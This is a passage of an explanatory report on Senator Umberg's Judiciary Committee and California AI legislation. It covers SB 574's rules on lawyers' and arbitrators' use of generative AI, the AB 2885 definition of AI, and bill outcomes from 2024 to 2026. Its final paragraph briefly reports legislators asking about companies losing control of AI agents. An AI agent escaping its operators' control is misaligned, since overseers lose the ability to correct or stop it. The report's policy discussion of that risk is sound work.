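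Supporters of a single national rule made two main arguments. The administration said that heavy regulation would hold back American companies in a race with China, and Trump argued in the order that the burden of complying with many different state laws would fall hardest on startups. Republicans in Congress also objected to California's influence. They titled a September 2025 House Judiciary Committee hearing *AI at a Crossroads* (2026) and framed the choice in its subtitle as "a nationwide strategy or Californication".

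TechNet, an industry group, had argued more narrowly at the July hearing on SB 53 that incident reporting might be "better suited for national coordination" because incidents can cross state borders and affect several industries. This argument is stronger than the general one about competition, because a state agency may see only part of a nationwide incident. But it supports creating a federal reporting system, and the order created nothing to replace SB 53's.

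An executive order also cannot cancel a state law by itself. KQED's *Trump's AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates* noted that only Congress has that authority. The day after the signing, California Attorney General Rob Bonta said it was too early to decide whether to sue.

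## What AI laws did Umberg write, and how did his committee treat other AI bills?

Umberg wrote or co-wrote three AI laws, none of which regulates frontier models. AB 2885 (2024), a joint bill with Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, set the definition of AI used in state law. SB 47 (2025) required an audit of a bar exam that the State Bar created partly with AI. SB 574 (2026) restricts how lawyers and arbitrators use generative AI.

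Umberg's colleagues wrote the bills on deepfakes and digital replicas (computer-made imitations of real people) that came to his committee in 2025. Senator Angelique Ashby, a committee member, wrote SB 11. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's bill summaries, it would have extended the laws on false impersonation and the use of a person's likeness to computer-made imitations. It also would have required the Judicial Council to review how AI affects evidence in court. Newsom vetoed it, doubting that the warnings it required would stop people from impersonating others. Assemblymember Lowenthal wrote an earlier bill on AI in court filings, AB 2811 (2024), according to a list from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

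SB 47 required the State Auditor to investigate what had gone wrong with the February 2025 bar exam, including AI's part in creating it, how the State Bar had awarded contracts, and what the problems had cost. The bill set no rules for using AI. It was an urgency measure, so it took effect as soon as Newsom signed it. Umberg also wrote SB 44, a privacy bill on data from brain-computer interfaces. It would have required companies to use the data only for the purpose for which they collected it and then delete it, but it stalled in the Appropriations Committee.

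### SB 574: AI in legal work

SB 574 was a response to lawyers filing invented quotations and cases. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for an appeal full of fake quotations from ChatGPT. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026), he said he had not checked them because he did not know that generative AI often makes up sources. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026) reports that 21 of the 23 quotations in one brief were fabricated, and cites a researcher's list of 1,641 legal decisions involving made-up AI content, mostly fake citations.

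The appeals court published its opinion as a warning, and Umberg's bill turned that warning into a rule that lawyers must personally check every citation in a filing. He took most of the other duties for lawyers from the state's existing standard on judges' use of AI. No outside group sponsored the bill. Umberg told the committee that AI was improving exponentially but was "far from perfect".

The bill also covered arbitrators, who decide disputes privately outside court. In September 2025, the American Arbitration Association had announced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes in which both sides agree to a decision based only on documents. The AI evaluates the claims and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews before it becomes final.

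The bill changed a good deal between the January hearing and its signing. The final text is in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026).

| Subject | January 2026 | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Delegating legal work | No express ban | Lawyers may not delegate the practice of law to generative AI |
| Confidential information | Lawyers may not enter it into a "public" AI system | Lawyers may enter it only into systems that limit access to themselves and authorized people bound to confidentiality |
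| AI errors | Lawyers must take reasonable steps to find and correct them | Same, with explicit mention of case and statutory citations |
| Citations in filings | A responsible lawyer must have read and verified each one | A responsible lawyer must have verified each one |
| Bias | Lawyers must avoid unlawful discrimination and remove biased or offensive content | No such duty |
| Disclosure | Lawyers must consider it for content given to the public | Lawyers must also tell the court when they use generative AI for documents they submit |
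| Arbitrators' decisions | No delegation to AI, plus several overlapping bans | No delegation of any part of the decision |
| AI information from outside the case record | Arbitrators must tell the parties before relying on it | Same |

Lawyers may still use AI for research and drafting if they follow these rules. The new duty to tell the court about their use of AI is probably the biggest change, since in January they would not have had to disclose it.

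Judges enforce the citation rule. Umberg put it in an existing law on improper filings, which lets a court penalize the lawyer and, in most cases, the law firm. A lawyer who withdraws or corrects the filing within 21 days avoids sanctions under that law. The other duties for lawyers are in the State Bar Act, so the State Bar presumably enforces them. There is no specific penalty for arbitrators. The bill does provide for a complaint procedure against arbitrators and mediators certified by the State Bar, but certification is voluntary.

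The June version of the bill would have required judges to disclose any reliance on generative AI in researching or drafting a ruling. The Los Angeles County Superior Court was then testing an AI clerk built on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Umberg agreed to drop the requirement in the Assembly. The law instead requires the Judicial Council to revisit its standard, under which judges are only asked to consider disclosing AI use in content they give the public. Lawyers must tell the judge when they use AI on a brief, but judges have no such duty to lawyers when they use it on a ruling.

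The bill had no known opponents in January. By July the American Arbitration Association opposed it unless Umberg amended it. The association warned that the bill's safeguards could "inadvertently impede innovation" and pointed to its own AI standards. It had reason to worry, because a ban on delegating "any part" of a decision is hard to reconcile with a tool that evaluates claims and drafts awards, even if a human checks the result. Umberg removed several of the overlapping bans but kept that one.

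Federal law overrides state rules that interfere with arbitration agreements, but Umberg's committee staff thought SB 574 avoided this conflict because it governed how arbitrators use AI and did not stop anyone from going to arbitration. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026) warned of unknown costs to the trial courts from extra motions and sanctions proceedings.

Umberg's committee passed the bill 13–0 on January 13, with Umberg voting yes, according to the California Legislature's *SB 574* (2026). The Assembly passed it 75–0 on August 31, and the Senate accepted the changes 39–0 the same day. Newsom signed it on September 30, the last day he could. It should take effect on January 1, 2027. Bloomberg Law's *California Attorney AI Guardrail Bill Advances to Newsom's Desk* called it the first legislation of its kind in the nation.

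### One definition of AI

In spring 2024 dozens of AI bills were moving through the legislature, and state law mentioned AI in several places without defining it. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), staff argued that legislators should define AI before passing new laws about it. They compared definitions from California's privacy agency, a 2020 federal law, the US standards agency NIST, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

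The definition they proposed covered any "engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input "how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments". The system could have "explicit or implicit objectives" and "may operate with varying levels of autonomy". Most of this wording came from the international definitions. Staff added some of NIST's wording and left out the lists of examples, such as predictions and recommendations. Wiener accepted this definition at the SB 1047 hearing.

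It became law through AB 2885, almost word for word. The final text differs mainly in saying that an AI system "varies in its level of autonomy" and "can" infer how to generate outputs. CalMatters' *AB 2885* (2024) dates the bill's enactment to September 28, 2024, the day before Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

Umberg's committee worked out the definition's wording with Wiener and others, and Bauer-Kahan introduced the bill that enacted it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2885 (Bauer-Kahan)* (April 2024) names only Bauer-Kahan in its heading and traces the wording to the OECD. Later staff analyses in both houses credit the law to Bauer-Kahan and Umberg.

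AB 2885 applied the definition to five existing areas of law:

- a state plan on deepfakes
- an inventory of high-risk automated decision systems in state government
- local reports on business subsidies
- the state's online community college
- social media companies' reports on their terms of service

Later bills could use the definition too, and the 2025 bill on AI auditors did. But it is so broad that bills still have to specify which systems they regulate, as SB 1047 did with computing power. SB 574 used a narrower definition of generative AI, similar to one in another 2024 law.

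### The committee's record in numbers

The digital technology chapter of the committee's summaries for 2025 includes 18 bills on AI, automated decision systems, chatbots and other bots, or deepfakes. Seven of them (39 percent) became law that year.

| Position at the end of 2025 | Bills |
|---|---|
| Law (7) | SB 53 (frontier models), SB 243 (companion chatbots), AB 316 (defenses in lawsuits), AB 489 (AI posing as licensed health professionals), AB 621 (deepfake pornography), AB 853 (tracing AI content), AB 979 (cybersecurity) |
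| Vetoed (3) | SB 7 (automated decisions about workers), SB 11 (digital replicas), AB 1064 (children's chatbots) |
| Stalled after Judiciary (7) | SB 420 and AB 1018 (automated decision systems), SB 468 (personal data), SB 503 (bias in health care), SB 813 (certified AI), AB 410 (bots), AB 1405 (AI auditors) |
| Still in Judiciary (1) | AB 412 (copyright) |

The count leaves out SB 47, which the summaries list under attorneys, and four bills on pricing algorithms. Including the pricing bills would make the count 8 out of 22. The legislative session lasts two years, and at least two of the bills that stalled in 2025, SB 813 and AB 1405, became law in 2026, bringing the total to half of the original 18.

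All but one of the 18 AI bills got past the Judiciary Committee. Most of those that stalled did so in Appropriations or on the Senate or Assembly floor.

The committee also had many AI bills in 2024. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *April 16, 2024 Bill Hearing* (2024) lists 26 bills for that day, two weeks after the hearing on SB 1047. They included Senator Becker's SB 942 on labeling AI content, Senator Dodd's SB 896 on state agencies' use of AI, and two AI bills by Senator Padilla. SB 942 became law. Newsom vetoed one of Padilla's bills, SB 892, which would have set standards for state purchases of automated decision systems. He said parts of it would disrupt work already under way.

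A bill by Senator Hurtado on pricing algorithms was on the same agenda, but it was pulled before the hearing. In 2025 she introduced a similar bill, SB 295, which passed the Senate but failed on the Assembly floor.

### Bills the committee narrowed, passed or held

The clearest case of the committee narrowing an AI bill is Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, which it heard on April 29, 2025. The bill gave anyone sued over an injury a complete defense if a private body had certified the AI involved, except against claims of intentional misconduct.

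Staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee supported independent evaluation but objected strongly to the immunity. In their example, a company notices serious safety problems in a certified self-driving system, puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not recover damages from the company or the developer. Staff also expected certifiers to compete for business by lowering their standards. Fathom, the group sponsoring the bill, hoped to become a certifier.

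Supporters, including a group of academics and policy experts, argued that independent specialists could update safety standards faster than a government agency. That speed was a good reason to use outside evaluators, but not to give the companies immunity. The Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out that a company could already tell a court it had followed good industry standards.

McNerney agreed to replace the complete defense with a rebuttable presumption. A court would start by assuming that the developer of a certified system had taken due care, but the injured person could present evidence that it had not. The protection no longer covered companies that used the system. The attorney general would also have to set minimum standards for certifiers' plans and rules on their conflicts of interest.

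Staff viewed AB 1405, Bauer-Kahan's bill on AI auditors, much more favorably and recommended no amendments. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), written for the July 1 hearing, describes a public state register of people who audit AI systems under state law. Under the bill, auditors could not have a financial interest in a company they audited, apart from their fee, or take a job there within a year. They would also have to publish their procedures in enough detail for others to judge them.

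The Business Software Alliance objected that AI auditing was too immature, with no comprehensive standards and no good system for policing auditors' conduct. That was a stronger argument against requiring audits than against this bill, which proposed conduct rules but did not require any company to be audited. TechNet and other industry groups objected that existing law already protected whistleblowers at auditing firms.

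Both bills became law in 2026. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) said they created a state-recognized framework for AI audits, similar to those in Connecticut and Virginia. Another new law requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots, which may give the registered auditors some of their first work. Umberg's staff had suggested independent audits for SB 1047 two years earlier.

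AB 412, also by Bauer-Kahan, was the only one of the 18 AI bills still in Judiciary at the end of 2025. It would have helped copyright owners find out whether a developer had used their registered works to train a generative model. Umberg may have chosen not to bring it to a vote, or Bauer-Kahan may have wanted more time. Their committees held a joint hearing that December, which at least kept the subject under discussion. The committee voted down a related bill in 2025, AB 1337, which covered how government agencies handle personal information, but allowed its author to try again.

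McNerney also wrote SB 7, on automated decisions about workers. It passed the legislature in 2025, but Newsom vetoed it, partly because it required notices even for harmless tools. On September 30, 2026, he signed a different version, SB 947. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) explains that SB 947 bars employers from relying only on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If an employer relies mainly on such a system, a person must corroborate its output.

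### The October 2026 hearing

Umberg and his committee appear to have had no part in the Assembly privacy committee's October 27 hearing on SB 53. Leathley (2026) reported in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* that Assembly members asked AI executives and experts about cases where companies had lost control of AI agents. Bauer-Kahan promised a package of bills when the legislature returns, but Umberg will have left the Senate by then.
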